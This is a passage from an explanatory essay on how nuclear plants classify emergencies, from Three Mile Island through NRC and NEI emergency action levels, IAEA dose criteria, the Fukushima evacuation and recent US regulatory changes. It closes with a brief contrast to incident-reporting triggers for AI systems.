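| About 7:45 | The plant reaches the NRC's regional office, where staff are arriving for work |

About half the core melted, although the containment building held and little radioactive material reached the public. The delay occurred even though the plant already had an emergency plan with named classes. The crew had misread the cause of the accident and did not see how serious it was.

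Officials outside the plant had trouble too. On 30 March a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above one of the plant's vents. NRC officials recommended an evacuation without knowing where the crew had taken the reading. After receiving conflicting advice, the governor asked pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, says in *Actions to Protect the Public in an Emergency due to Severe Conditions* (2013) that officials acted late at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima because nobody had set criteria beforehand. Officials could not settle on criteria during the accidents either, because emotions ran high and people distrusted them.

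Within six months of the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Draft Emergency Action Level Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-0610, 1979) replaced the old emergency classes with four new ones. The two lowest were meant to give outside authorities prompt notice of minor events that "could lead to more serious consequences given operator error or equipment failure". The NRC's examples for the lowest class included a relief valve that fails to close and the start of emergency cooling. Both had happened in the first minutes of the accident. Under the new guidelines, the crew should have called the state soon after 4 a.m. instead of at 7:02.

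### The four classes

American plants still use these classes, though one has a slightly different name now. The descriptions below follow the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, and the actions and frequencies come from the 1979 guidelines.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Prepared actions | Expected frequency per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining, but no release that needs an off-site response is likely | Call state and local authorities; add staff on shift | Once or twice a year |
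| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Open the emergency centres; send radiation teams around the site; update the authorities at least every 15 minutes | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Send radiation teams off the site; put evacuation staff at their posts; inform the public | Once in 100 to 5,000 years |
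| General Emergency | Serious core damage has begun or soon will, and radioactive material could escape | Tell people nearby to shelter, and evacuate them where there is time | Less than once in 5,000 years |

The NRC warned that these frequencies were very uncertain. For today's 95 reactors, they would mean 95 to 190 Unusual Events and one to ten Alerts a year, and no more than one General Emergency in about 50 years.

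There would therefore be at least 5,000 Unusual Events for every General Emergency, and you could fairly call nearly all of them false alarms. But declaring one takes only some phone calls and staff time, so it is worth doing even when the chance of a serious accident is tiny. The NRC also saw the calls as useful unannounced tests of the line to outside authorities. An unnecessary evacuation has no such benefit, so the conditions for a General Emergency are much harder to meet.

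An accident need not pass through the emergency classes in order of severity. The IAEA expects that an accident serious enough to threaten the public would most probably start as a General Emergency, so it tells local officials not to count on an earlier Alert to give them time to assemble their staff.

### From a reading to a declaration

An emergency action level (EAL) is an observable criterion, set in advance, for placing a plant in an emergency class. Most American plants take theirs from NEI 99-01, a guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). The NRC has endorsed the latest version, Revision 7, in its own guidance, according to the Federal Register (2025). NEI (2024) summarised the changes in that version.

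The guide gives the wording of each criterion but leaves blanks for the numbers, because a water level or radiation reading that is dangerous at one plant may be normal at another. Engineers at each plant fill in the blanks before any accident. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (draft of Revision 7) says the aim is for two plants to declare the same emergency class after similar events.

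During an accident, the process runs as follows:

1. An instrument reading crosses its limit, or somebody reports an event such as a fire.
2. The shift manager compares it with the plant's list of action levels.
3. If it meets one, the shift manager declares the matching class. Federal rules allow 15 minutes for this, counted from when the information became available.
4. The plant notifies state and local authorities within another 15 minutes.
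5. Each organisation starts the actions it has prepared for that class.

The shift manager can declare an emergency without permission from the company's head office or the NRC. The IAEA argues that the shift manager must have this authority because only the person running the shift knows enough about the plant to make the declaration in time. Officials outside the plant need similar authority to order protective actions without consulting anyone, because "there would be no time for meetings to decide on what to do."

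The time limit restricts what can serve as a criterion. NEI dropped one that depended on laboratory analysis of water samples, partly because the analysis could take hours. Many of the remaining criteria have a built-in delay. For example, losing all outside and on-site AC power to the emergency circuits while the reactor is cold and shut down becomes an Alert only after 15 minutes. The delay prevents false alarms when the power fails only briefly. The crew assesses the failure during the delay, so it doesn't get another 15 minutes to decide. It should declare the Alert as soon as the 15 minutes are up, or earlier if the power clearly won't return in time.

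### Symptoms and events

The IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) divides action levels into two types, symptom-based and event-based. A symptom-based criterion is a measurement on a scale, such as the temperature above the fuel or the water level in the reactor. An event-based criterion is something that has plainly happened, such as an earthquake, a fire, a total loss of AC power or an armed intrusion.

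Criteria based on symptoms are especially useful when the crew doesn't understand the accident. At Three Mile Island, an event-based criterion such as "a relief valve has failed to close" would not have helped, because the operators believed the valve had closed. But they could see that the emergency pumps had started, so a rule tied to the pumps would have worked whatever they thought the cause was.

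Event-based criteria are quick to recognise and can give earlier warning, since an earthquake may have damaged equipment that nobody has yet tried to use. But the same event can be harmless or disastrous, so a plant often needs a symptom as well before it moves to a higher class. In the IAEA's scheme, a total loss of AC power is at least an Alert. It becomes a Facility Emergency, a class for dangers confined to the site, if the coolant is also hotter than its boiling point, and a Site Area Emergency if the coolant system has also been breached.

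Nobody can list every accident in advance, so both NEI and the IAEA include criteria that rest on the judgement of the person in charge. That person can declare a higher class than the readings require, which can prevent a missed alarm. They may not ignore a criterion that the plant has met, so an optimistic manager cannot explain the readings away.

### Counting the barriers

Most reactors have three barriers between the radioactive material and the public. The fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding, which sit inside the coolant system, made up of the reactor vessel and its pipes. A strong containment building surrounds both. The crew treats each barrier as intact, potentially lost or lost.

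The examples below come from NEI's criteria for pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the United States. These reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling.

| Barrier | Potentially lost if, for example | Lost if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | Water in the reactor vessel stays at or below a set level for more than 15 minutes while no pump is adding any | Radioactivity in the coolant shows that more than 2% of the cladding has failed |
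| Coolant system | The crew cannot isolate a leak, and it is large enough to require the emergency cooling pumps | The coolant is no longer below its boiling point |
| Containment | The building contains a flammable mixture of gases | The crew must seal the building but cannot close a path from its atmosphere to the outside |

Having judged each barrier, the crew looks up the combination:

| State of the barriers | Class |
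|---|---|
| Only the containment is lost or potentially lost | None under this rule, though another criterion may apply |
| The cladding or the coolant system is lost or potentially lost | Alert |
| Any two barriers are lost or potentially lost | Site Area Emergency |
| Two barriers are lost, and the third is lost or potentially lost | General Emergency |

Three barriers, each with three possible states, give 27 combinations. Four of them are Alerts, 16 are Site Area Emergencies and four are General Emergencies. In two others only the containment is affected, and in the last all three barriers are intact. A problem with the containment alone is treated as less serious because, while the other two barriers hold, there is little radioactive material in the building to escape.

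Several alarms are weaker evidence of danger when they share a cause, but the loss of several barriers is no less serious. If one power fault destroys two barriers, only one is left, and the public is as exposed as if two separate faults had destroyed them. The barrier rule is based on how much protection remains, so two losses should count in full even when they have the same cause.

A single faulty instrument can still distort the evidence about more than one barrier. NEI uses radiation monitors in the containment as evidence about all three barriers, with a different limit for each. If a monitor failed and showed an extremely high reading, a crew that believed it would judge the cladding lost and the containment potentially lost, and would declare a Site Area Emergency. The crew would not judge the coolant system lost, because that also requires an uncontrolled fall in the water level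 of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. If NEI did not require this second condition, one broken monitor could lead the crew to declare a General Emergency. NEI's own concern was that a working monitor could detect radiation through the pipe walls when nothing had leaked.

The IAEA's barrier rule is simpler, with no separate state for a potential loss. Losing any barrier is at least an Alert, and losing the cladding or the coolant system is a Facility Emergency. Losing the containment and one other barrier is a Site Area Emergency. Losing both the cladding and the coolant system is a General Emergency, even if the containment is undamaged. Under the American rule, the same situation would be a Site Area Emergency until something also threatened the containment.

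### One leak, from Alert to General Emergency

In the following invented accident, a pipe in the coolant system of a pressurised water reactor breaks at 2 a.m. The times show when the crew can see that the plant has met each condition. The crew then has up to 15 minutes to declare the emergency class, unless the condition already includes a 15-minute wait, in which case it should declare at once.

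| Time | What the crew sees | Cladding | Coolant system | Containment | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The pipe breaks and the emergency pumps start | Intact | Potentially lost | Intact | Alert |
| 2:20 | The coolant reaches its boiling point | Intact | Lost | Intact | Alert |
| 2:50 | The emergency pumps fail | Intact | Lost | Intact | Alert |
| 3:10 | The water has been too low for more than 15 minutes, with no flow from the pumps | Potentially lost | Lost | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
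| 3:40 | The temperature above the fuel passes its upper limit, and the crew starts the procedure for restoring cooling | Lost | Lost | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
| 3:55 | The procedure has not worked after 15 minutes | Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General Emergency |

The plant reaches the highest emergency class before any radioactive material has left the building. The containment may still be undamaged at 3:55, but NEI counts it as potentially lost because the crew has failed to cool the core, and a melting core can produce heat, pressure and hydrogen that the building may not withstand.

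The choice of rule changes how much warning the public gets. Under the NRC's 1979 examples, a leak too large for the plant's ordinary make-up pumps was already a Site Emergency, so this accident would probably have started in that class. Under the IAEA's 2024 rule, it becomes a General Emergency by 3:40, when the cladding and coolant system are both lost, and possibly sooner, because the IAEA also counts losses that the crew expects. In an IAEA example from 2013 that also begins with a broken pipe, the shift supervisor declares a General Emergency when the safety systems fail to keep the core covered. In this accident, that could happen soon after 2:50, about an hour before the American barrier rule requires a declaration. An American shift manager could also declare that early, but only by using judgement.

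### Radiation doses as triggers

All the barrier criteria in this accident are leading indicators. The American scheme also has criteria based on the radiation dose that people have received, or could receive, at or beyond a set point, usually the edge of the site. These doses are given in millirem, and an average American receives roughly 620 millirem a year from natural sources and medical scans together.

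| Dose to the whole body | Dose to the thyroid | Class |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 millirem | More than 50 millirem | Alert |
| More than 100 millirem | More than 500 millirem | Site Area Emergency |
| More than 1,000 millirem | More than 5,000 millirem | General Emergency |

The highest figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, whose guides recommend protecting the public early in an accident if projected doses reach 1,000 to 5,000 millirem. The trigger for an Alert is 1% of the lower value, or 10 millirem, which is about what a person ordinarily receives in six days. A dose that small is hardly a health concern, but it shows that the plant has lost control of some radioactive material.

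NEI gives crews three ways to find out whether the plant has met one of these criteria. The quickest is to check whether a radiation monitor has stayed above a preset reading for 15 minutes. Engineers work backwards from the dose to calculate that reading, assuming a particular mixture of radioactive substances and particular weather. The second is to calculate the dose from the actual weather and the state of the plant. If that result is available, the crew should use it instead of the preset reading, which could be too high or too low for the actual conditions. The third is to send a team out to measure. For an Alert, the team must find either more than 10 milliroentgen an hour (about 10 millirem an hour) that the crew expects to last at least an hour, or samples that indicate a high enough thyroid dose.

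The team's measurement is a lagging indicator because the release has already happened. A calculated dose is harder to classify because it may describe a release that has begun but has not yet reached anyone. In that case, it is a lagging indicator of the release but a leading indicator of injury.

Meeting one criterion of either kind is enough to put a plant in an emergency class. The IAEA explains that the crew checks every category that applies and declares the highest class that results. A high dose can therefore raise the class even if the barriers seem sound, but a normal dose can't lower it if they have failed. In the invented accident, the plant would be in a General Emergency at 3:55 even though a team at the fence would find nothing unusual.

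The dose criteria are useful mainly when the barrier criteria miss something. A crew may misread its instruments, as at Three Mile Island, or the radioactive material may come from somewhere outside the three barriers, such as a waste tank or the pool that holds used fuel. NEI also provides a leading criterion for the pool, based on its water level. If the crew can't restore the water to a set mark near the top of the fuel racks within an hour, that alone is a General Emergency.

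Countries can choose the dose at which they take urgent action to protect the public, and the IAEA suggests 100 millisieverts (10,000 millirem) in the first seven days. It sets the trigger for a General Emergency at the dose a country has chosen, and the trigger for a Site Area Emergency at a tenth of that. With the suggested dose, the IAEA's scheme is less strict about doses than the American one, although it is stricter about barriers. A projected dose of 1,000 millirem, for example, would be a General Emergency in the United States but only a Site Area Emergency in a country that used the IAEA's figure.

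### Why the IAEA would not wait for a release

The IAEA rejects the simplest alternative, which is to evacuate only when monitors outside the plant detect a dangerous release. That would cause few false alarms, since an equipment fault alone wouldn't trigger an evacuation, but the worst releases can hurt people too quickly. Within about 2 to 5 km of the plant, the radioactive cloud could injure and kill people within hours. Within 15 to 30 km, people who inhaled it could have a higher risk of cancer. Protective action is most effective when it starts before the cloud arrives.

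The IAEA's second reason is that damage to the fuel is the last step a crew can reliably foresee, so a trigger placed any later would depend on luck. Operators who have lost the means of cooling the fuel can tell that it will overheat, and they may have hours of warning. But they can't tell when the containment will fail, because that may depend on a hydrogen explosion, a build-up of pressure or an open path that nobody has found. Most serious releases would also escape by routes without monitors, and even while one was under way, the control room might not know how large it was or how long it would last.

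In the IAEA's model response, the shift supervisor declares a General Emergency within 15 minutes of the first signs and calls the responsible official within 30. Warnings go out within 45 minutes, and people begin to act within an hour. For a large reactor, the prepared actions depend on distance:

- Within 3 to 5 km, people take iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid, and leave as soon as they safely can.
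- Within 15 to 30 km, people take the tablets and stay indoors, then leave if a severe release is still possible and the roads are clear of those from the inner zone.
- Within as much as 300 km, people stop eating local produce that they can do without, and farmers put grazing animals on covered feed.

None of these actions requires a radiation measurement first. The IAEA also advises against relying on computer forecasts of where the radioactive cloud will go, because the wind can change and the crew can't say how large the release will be or when it will happen.

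### The ten-hour marker

Evacuation takes time and can kill people, especially patients in hospitals and nursing homes. In its 2024 guidance, the IAEA therefore asks experts to forecast when a release will start, how long it will last and how large it will be. The experts call the release "immediate" if officials wouldn't have time to evacuate the inner zone first, and "deferred" if they would. Experts from several countries put the boundary at around ten hours after officials receive the recommendation to protect the public, because they saw a significant risk that officials wouldn't finish the evacuation in less time.

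Suppose the containment in the hypothetical accident fails at 2 p.m. If officials receive the recommendation to evacuate at 4 a.m., they have ten hours to move people before the release. If they wait for a dose reading at the fence, the release will already have begun, and people will be on the roads as the radioactive cloud passes over them.

A second marker is how long the release will last. If it will end within about eight hours, the length of an average night, people may be safer indoors than driving at night in bad weather. The IAEA suggests that evacuation might not be justified when a release is immediate and short.

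The 2024 markers require a kind of forecast that the IAEA had earlier described as mostly impossible. In 2013 it held that control rooms can't predict the timing or duration of most severe releases, and that officials should not delay an evacuation just because a release has begun. The IAEA limits the problem by treating the markers as a matter of expert judgement and by insisting that forecasting must not delay the actions that follow a General Emergency. The state of the plant remains the trigger for those actions, and the forecast helps officials adjust them, for example by extending an evacuation.

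### After a release

Once radioactive material has settled on the ground, officials can no longer tell from the state of the reactor which places are dangerous. Rain and shifting winds leave the material in patches, and after Chernobyl, residents of some places more than 50 km away needed to be relocated. Officials then use operational intervention levels (OILs), which are levels measured in the environment that call for a protective action. Experts calculate the OILs beforehand, and survey teams compare their measurements with them.

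The three main levels for radiation from the ground have default values in microsieverts per hour, a unit equal to a tenth of a millirem per hour:

| Level | Default dose rate | Action | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIL1 | 1,000 | Evacuate | Within a day |
| OIL2 | 100 at first, 25 after ten days | Relocate | Within a week to a month |
| OIL3 | 1 | Restrict local food, milk and rainwater | Within days |

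A person who stood outdoors at the first of these dose rates would receive 24 millisieverts in a day and, if the rate stayed the same, would pass the IAEA's suggested limit of 100 millisieverts in just over four days. The real dose would be lower because the material decays and walls block some of the radiation. The experts who set the levels did such calculations in advance, so a survey team only has to read a meter and look up the action. Other IAEA levels cover contamination of skin, food and the thyroid.

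These are lagging indicators, but they work here for the same reason that counting rashes works on the solvent line. Once the cloud has gone, people on contaminated ground receive their dose over days or weeks, so most of it can still be prevented. These indicators can also show that an action is no longer necessary. The food restrictions around the plant begin with the General Emergency, before anyone has tested the food, and officials can lift them where samples are below the limit.

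### Emergency classes and the INES scale

News reports of nuclear accidents often give a number from 1 to 7, which is a rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), not an emergency class. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the scale in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event was. Level 1 is an anomaly and level 7 a major accident, and each step represents a roughly tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island rates a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima both rate a 7.

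Officials base an INES rating on what happened and can revise it as they learn more. The rating doesn't trigger any emergency action, and it can take weeks to settle, which is too slow for deciding whether to evacuate. Japan rated the damaged Fukushima reactors at level 5 a week after the tsunami and raised the accident to level 7 on 12 April 2011, a month after the evacuation began.

The class and the rating can also differ widely for the same accident. If the crew in the invented accident had declared a General Emergency when the pumps failed and then restarted them before the fuel was damaged, the event would have rated no higher than level 3. The low rating would not show that the declaration was a mistake, since nobody could have known at 2:50 that the pumps would restart.

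## Who decides how early is too early?

The NRC wrote the first American list of emergency triggers in 1979. Since 1992 the nuclear industry has drafted the lists and the NRC has decided whether to accept them, according to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025). NEI now drafts them on behalf of the operators who must use them.

Its latest list, Revision 7 of NEI 99-01, took about three years to settle. NRC staff met NEI to comment on a draft in October 2022, and NEI sent its answers that December (*NEI Responses to NRC Comments on Draft NEI 99-01, Revision 7*, NEI, 2022). They argued over a later version at public meetings in March and April 2024, and NEI finished the text that September. The NRC then gave the public 30 days to comment on its plan to endorse the list, and endorsed it on 25 September 2025 (notice of *Regulatory Guide*, NRC,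 2025).

The endorsement is advice, so a plant need not adopt the new list, and one that wants to convert its whole scheme applies to amend its licence. Two similar plants may therefore classify the same event differently for some years, although a common list was supposed to prevent this.

### Fewer small emergencies

The table compares Revision 7 with Revision 6, from 2012. Most of the changes make it harder to declare one of the two lowest classes. A "train" is one of several duplicate sets of safety equipment.

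| Event | Class under Revision 6 | Class under Revision 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A release above twice the permitted limits for an hour | Unusual Event | None |
| A tornado strikes the site but does no important damage | Unusual Event | None |
| The control room loses key instruments for 15 minutes during normal running | Unusual Event | None |
| An automatic shutdown fails, but operators promptly shut the reactor down from the control panel | Unusual Event | None |
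| The control panel fails to shut it down as well | Alert | Unusual Event |
| Radiation or gas blocks the way to equipment needed to run or shut down the plant | Alert | Unusual Event |
| A fire, flood or earthquake impairs one safety train | Alert | None |
| A fire, flood or earthquake impairs two safety trains | Alert | Alert |

Where the last column says "none", another criterion may still apply. Three Alerts became Unusual Events, since radiation and gas had separate entries.

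NEI gave nearly the same reason for each deletion, that the event carries little risk and the plant can handle it with ordinary procedures. Radiation staff can trace a small release without help from an emergency centre. A reactor that is cold and shut down for maintenance holds plenty of water and has a large crew on site around the clock, so losing all but one of its power supplies is less urgent than it would be at full power. NEI wrote of the tornado that "absent a consequence, there is no potential degradation of plant safety." It expects another criterion to apply if things get worse.

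NEI's test differs from the one the NRC used after Three Mile Island. In 1979 the NRC wanted to hear about minor events because a mistake or a second failure could make them serious. NEI asks whether the event needs an emergency response as it stands. A tornado that has just crossed the site may have damaged a backup generator that nobody has yet tried to start, so it would warrant a phone call under the older test but not under NEI's.

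NEI's promise that another criterion will apply is weakest for leaks from the coolant system. NEI deleted the Unusual Event for such leaks because it considered the lower limit set by the barrier criteria suitable, but it also raised that limit. At pressurised water reactors, a leak used to be an Alert if the crew couldn't isolate it and needed a standby pump to replace the water. Now it must be large enough to require the emergency cooling pumps. A leak between those two sizes has therefore gone from an Alert to no declaration, unless something else is wrong. NEI argues that the new limit fits the definition of an Alert better, and that the plant's licence would still require the crew to act on the leak.

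Even with the deletions, outside authorities would probably be told promptly about an accident like Three Mile Island. The coolant there reached its boiling point within minutes, which is enough for an Alert under Revision 7. But the authorities would lose notice of less advanced events.

Suppose an Unusual Event costs the plant and the local authorities $20,000 in staff time. On the NRC's 1979 estimates, there would be at least 5,000 Unusual Events for every General Emergency, so the declarations would cost at least $100 million per General Emergency. A few hours' warning of a large release near a town could plausibly be worth that. But this is an average over all the triggers. If the deleted triggers lead to a General Emergency only once in 100,000 declarations, each useful warning from them costs $2 billion, and NEI is right to drop them. NEI described these risks as low without giving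 odds, so outsiders can't easily check whether a given trigger is worth keeping.

Some changes, such as the one involving the slow laboratory test of water samples, had more to do with whether a crew could use the trigger at all. NEI also argued that a liquid release would be diluted before it reached the site boundary, and that any release strong enough to matter there would already have met another criterion.

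Another case arises during refuelling, when pumps carry away the fuel's remaining heat. If the water falls too low, the pumps can no longer draw it in. Under Revision 6, a low water level triggered a Site Area Emergency if the containment was open. At many plants the temporary gauges could not read that low or became unreliable, and Revision 6 told those plants to leave the trigger out. For pressurised water reactors, NEI replaced it with a loss of pump flow lasting more than 30 minutes because of falling water. The warning now comes at least half an hour later at plants with good gauges, but plants without them gain a warning they did not have. That seems a fair trade for the industry as a whole, though NEI could have let plants with good gauges keep the old trigger.

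NEI also added a few triggers. For example, if a plant's earthquake sensors are out of service, the crew can now declare an Unusual Event when people in the control room feel a tremor and the shift manager confirms it some other way.

### What the NRC kept

The NRC's staff did not press to keep most of the small emergencies. For the release above twice the limits and the loss of instruments, they asked only for a clearer explanation (Young, 2024, *NEI responses to the NRC staff comments on NEI 99-01, Revision 7*). They asked NEI to restore an Unusual Event for hazards that keep staff from reaching the site by car. NEI agreed, except for plants that have already brought in their emergency staff before a hurricane or storm. That exception makes sense if the purpose of a declaration is to assemble people.

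They resisted harder over radiation monitors. NEI had removed the preset monitor readings because the crew's own dose calculation will nearly always be more accurate. Young said that a plant using both might declare one class from the monitor and, minutes later, a different one from the calculation. State officials would then have two conflicting messages and less reason to trust the plant. Young also pointed out that the NRC expects accurate classification and does not accept a class that is too high or too low.

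NEI offered to restore the readings for the two highest emergency classes but not for an Alert, because officials don't evacuate people in response to an Alert. The final version restores them for all three classes, for use until the crew has its own calculation.

The NRC was right to insist on keeping the preset readings. A preset reading is crude, but it needs only a working monitor and someone to look at it, while a dose calculation also needs a trained person who is free to do it. The reading does little harm, because the crew sets it aside when the calculation works, and it may be all they have if the calculation fails. NEI had raised the same objection while drafting Revision 6, and the NRC staff had kept the readings then too.

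NEI also wanted to stop using the containment monitors as evidence that the coolant system had failed, because their readings had confused crews in drills. The NRC wanted to keep them, and the compromise was the second condition, a falling water level.

Young's most direct warning about declaring too high an emergency class came in a dispute over how to classify a loss of cooling through the steam generators. Revision 6 counted this one fault against both the cladding and the coolant system, which immediately made it a Site Area Emergency. NEI wanted to count it only against the coolant system, which would make it an Alert, because crews have a prepared way to cool the core without the steam generators. Young argued that some local officials take precautions at a Site Area Emergency, and that unnecessary precautions put the public at risk.

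The bargaining has continued since the endorsement. NEI had tried to delete the Site Area Emergency criterion for a reactor that will not shut down and is losing its cooling, arguing that the barrier criteria covered it, but the criterion remained. A boiling-water reactor can meet it if, for example, the crew cannot keep the water above a minimum level. In June 2026, *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (Young, 2026) asked the NRC to let these plants also require that the flow of steam through the core be too low.

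Low water alone doesn't prove that cooling has failed, because enough steam will keep the cladding below 1,500°F even when part of the core is uncovered. That supports the request to require both readings, but requiring both makes a missed alarm more likely. NEI's document listed the NRC's answer as still to be determined.

### The evacuation at Fukushima

No American plant declared a General Emergency in the four decades after Three Mile Island, so the best evidence on the negative effects of the highest level of response comes from Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011.

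| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 2:46 p.m. | The earthquake strikes and the running reactors shut down |
| About 3:40 p.m. | The tsunami floods the backup generators |
| 7:03 p.m. | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 8:50 p.m. | Fukushima Prefecture orders everyone within 2 km to leave |
| 9:23 p.m. | The government extends this to 3 km and tells people within 10 km to stay indoors |
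| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | The government extends the evacuation to 10 km |
| 3:36 p.m. | Hydrogen explodes in the first reactor building |
| 6:25 p.m. | The government extends the evacuation to 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | The government tells people between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors |

The first evacuation order came more than five hours after the generators flooded. Officials then enlarged the zone three times in less than 22 hours, so some families had to move again soon after they arrived.

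The frailest people suffered most. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, some after long journeys without proper care. Over the following years the prefecture recognised more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, which were caused by illness, exhaustion or suicide rather than directly by the earthquake or tsunami. That total includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so the evacuation itself caused fewer deaths.

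The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that leaving the 20 km zone spared adults up to about 50 millisieverts. A common rule of thumb is that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds 5 percentage points to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer, so 50 millisieverts adds about 0.25 points. Roughly 78,000 people lived in the zone. If all of them had been spared the full 50 millisieverts, certainly an overestimate, the evacuation would have prevented about 195 deaths from cancer. The committee found no illness among residents that it could attribute to radiation.

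On these figures, the evacuation probably killed more people than it saved. Philip Thomas of the University of Bristol and colleagues went further in 2017, arguing that the doses did not justify relocating anyone. Their method compares the cost of relocation with the length of life it saves, using doses that scientists worked out afterwards and nobody knew on the night of 11 March. Much of the radioactive material blew out to sea, and officials had feared far larger releases, so the order may still have been reasonable when they gave it.

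In 2015, Michio Murakami and colleagues made a more useful comparison for nursing homes near the Fukushima plant. They calculated that the hurried evacuation caused a greater loss of life expectancy than a dose of 100 millisieverts to the residents and staff would have. A careful evacuation, with medical care on the way and a suitable place to go, would have caused almost none. Much of the harm therefore came from haste and poor preparation. An earlier declaration gives hospitals more time to find ambulances and beds, so the deaths at Fukushima are a poor argument for declaring emergencies later. They do show why a declaration shouldn't be treated as an order for everyone to leave at once.

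### Should officials take longer to decide?

In June 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to require that protective actions in a General Emergency "will likely do more good than harm". McKenna wanted the NRC to count deaths from long displacement as well as from radiation, and to give officials tools to weigh the two. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025) reports McKenna's estimate that displacement could kill 12 times as many members of the public as radiation in one scenario, and 24 to 600 times as many in others. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed release and on how long people stay away.

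The NRC agreed in July 2025 to consider the petition in its rulemaking, according to its *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025). Of the five parties that had commented, NEI and a private citizen broadly supported McKenna's petition, while the Nuclear Energy Oversight Project and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear broadly opposed it.

Part of what McKenna asked for already exists. The Environmental Protection Agency says it set its dose guides by balancing the risk from radiation against the cost and risk of acting. It also tells assessors to use realistic figures, because combining cautious assumptions can lead officials to move people unnecessarily. But a dose guide covers the decision to leave and doesn't by itself account for what happens to an 85-year-old who spends the next two years in temporary housing.

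The more consequential part of the NRC's reply concerns the 15-minute limit for notifying state and local authorities. That limit rests on a 1975 study in which radioactive material could start escaping 30 minutes after an accident began. Later NRC studies found that severe accidents develop more slowly and release less of it, even when operators fail to stop them. The NRC now thinks the 30-minute assumption would probably no longer hold, and it will consider whether the timing of notices and recommendations should depend on the type of plant.

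One critic objected to relying on the newer studies, questioning how they treated the design failures of the Mark I reactor and the equipment available to limit an accident. The objection deserves some weight, since the reactors that melted down at Fukushima were Mark I designs. The NRC stood by the studies but acknowledged that they left out accidents in the pools that hold used fuel.

If the newer studies are right, officials could use the extra hours to make better decisions or to carry out a better evacuation. A commenter who supported McKenna suggested allowing more time to decide. Experience at Fukushima supports the second use, because the nursing homes there lacked time to prepare. A plant could keep the fast notice, which takes little effort, and officials could use the extra hours to move the sick with proper care while everyone else stays indoors.

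The opponents mainly argued that evacuation planning should expand and that McKenna's proposal would let the industry escape part of its liability. The NRC answered that a separate law governs liability. It had already rejected a 2012 petition to enlarge the emergency zones, which extend about 10 miles around plants. That petition drew 5,993 submissions, and the NRC decided in 2014 that the existing zones were large enough.

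### Deciding which accidents to plan for

The newest reforms may matter more than any single trigger, because they change which accidents a plant has to prepare for. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative set of emergency rules for these designs. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a voluntary route to a licence for new reactors. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026), emergency planning under Part 53 depends heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do.

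On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to offer performance-based emergency planning to every type of reactor, with zones fitted to each plant's design. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*, 2026). Emergency planning is one of the proposal's 17 measures, according to Power Magazine. NRC officials estimate that the whole package could save up to $1.86 billion (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

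NEI has written a method for this kind of planning, NEI 24-05, and its *Request for NRC Review and Endorsement of NEI 24-05* (2026) appeared in the NRC's public library in February. In questions for a June 2025 meeting, NRC staff noted that the first version let a plant begin by screening possible accidents, partly by the dose each would cause. That version also applied some requirements only if the emergency zone extended beyond the site boundary, so some plants might have no off-site zone.

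There is a good case for fitting the planning zone to the hazard instead of using a standard radius. A reactor that holds little fuel and whose accidents develop slowly can't release as much radioactive material as a large one, and making its neighbours rehearse an evacuation they will never need would waste money and perhaps frighten them.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists rejected that reasoning when Part 53 was still a proposal. In a statement that Common Dreams reported, he argued that a workable emergency plan is the key to limiting deaths in a disaster. The disagreement is about how far to trust the risk calculation. A crew can respond to boiling coolant without knowing why it is boiling, but a planning zone based on calculated accidents covers only those the engineers foresaw. If a different accident happens, the crew can still declare a General Emergency on time, but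 the area outside the fence may have no sirens, evacuation routes or trained officials. New designs also have the shortest operating records for checking the calculation.

In its 2025 reform proposals, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to let developers build reactors nearer to large populations, where an error in the calculation would expose more people. It also asked for probability thresholds below which designers could ignore an event.

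Fewer outsiders may check the results. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress established in 1957, has long reviewed the agency's safety decisions. A November 2026 rule limits the committee's work mostly to what the law requires, and the NRC's notice treats off-site emergency preparedness as outside the scope of its reviews, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December 2026.

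## What triggers escalation for AI systems now?

Most of the legal triggers for reporting incidents with advanced AI models apply only after harm has happened, and developers usually have days to report. American nuclear plants must declare an emergency within minutes, based on triggers that mostly apply before anyone is harmed.

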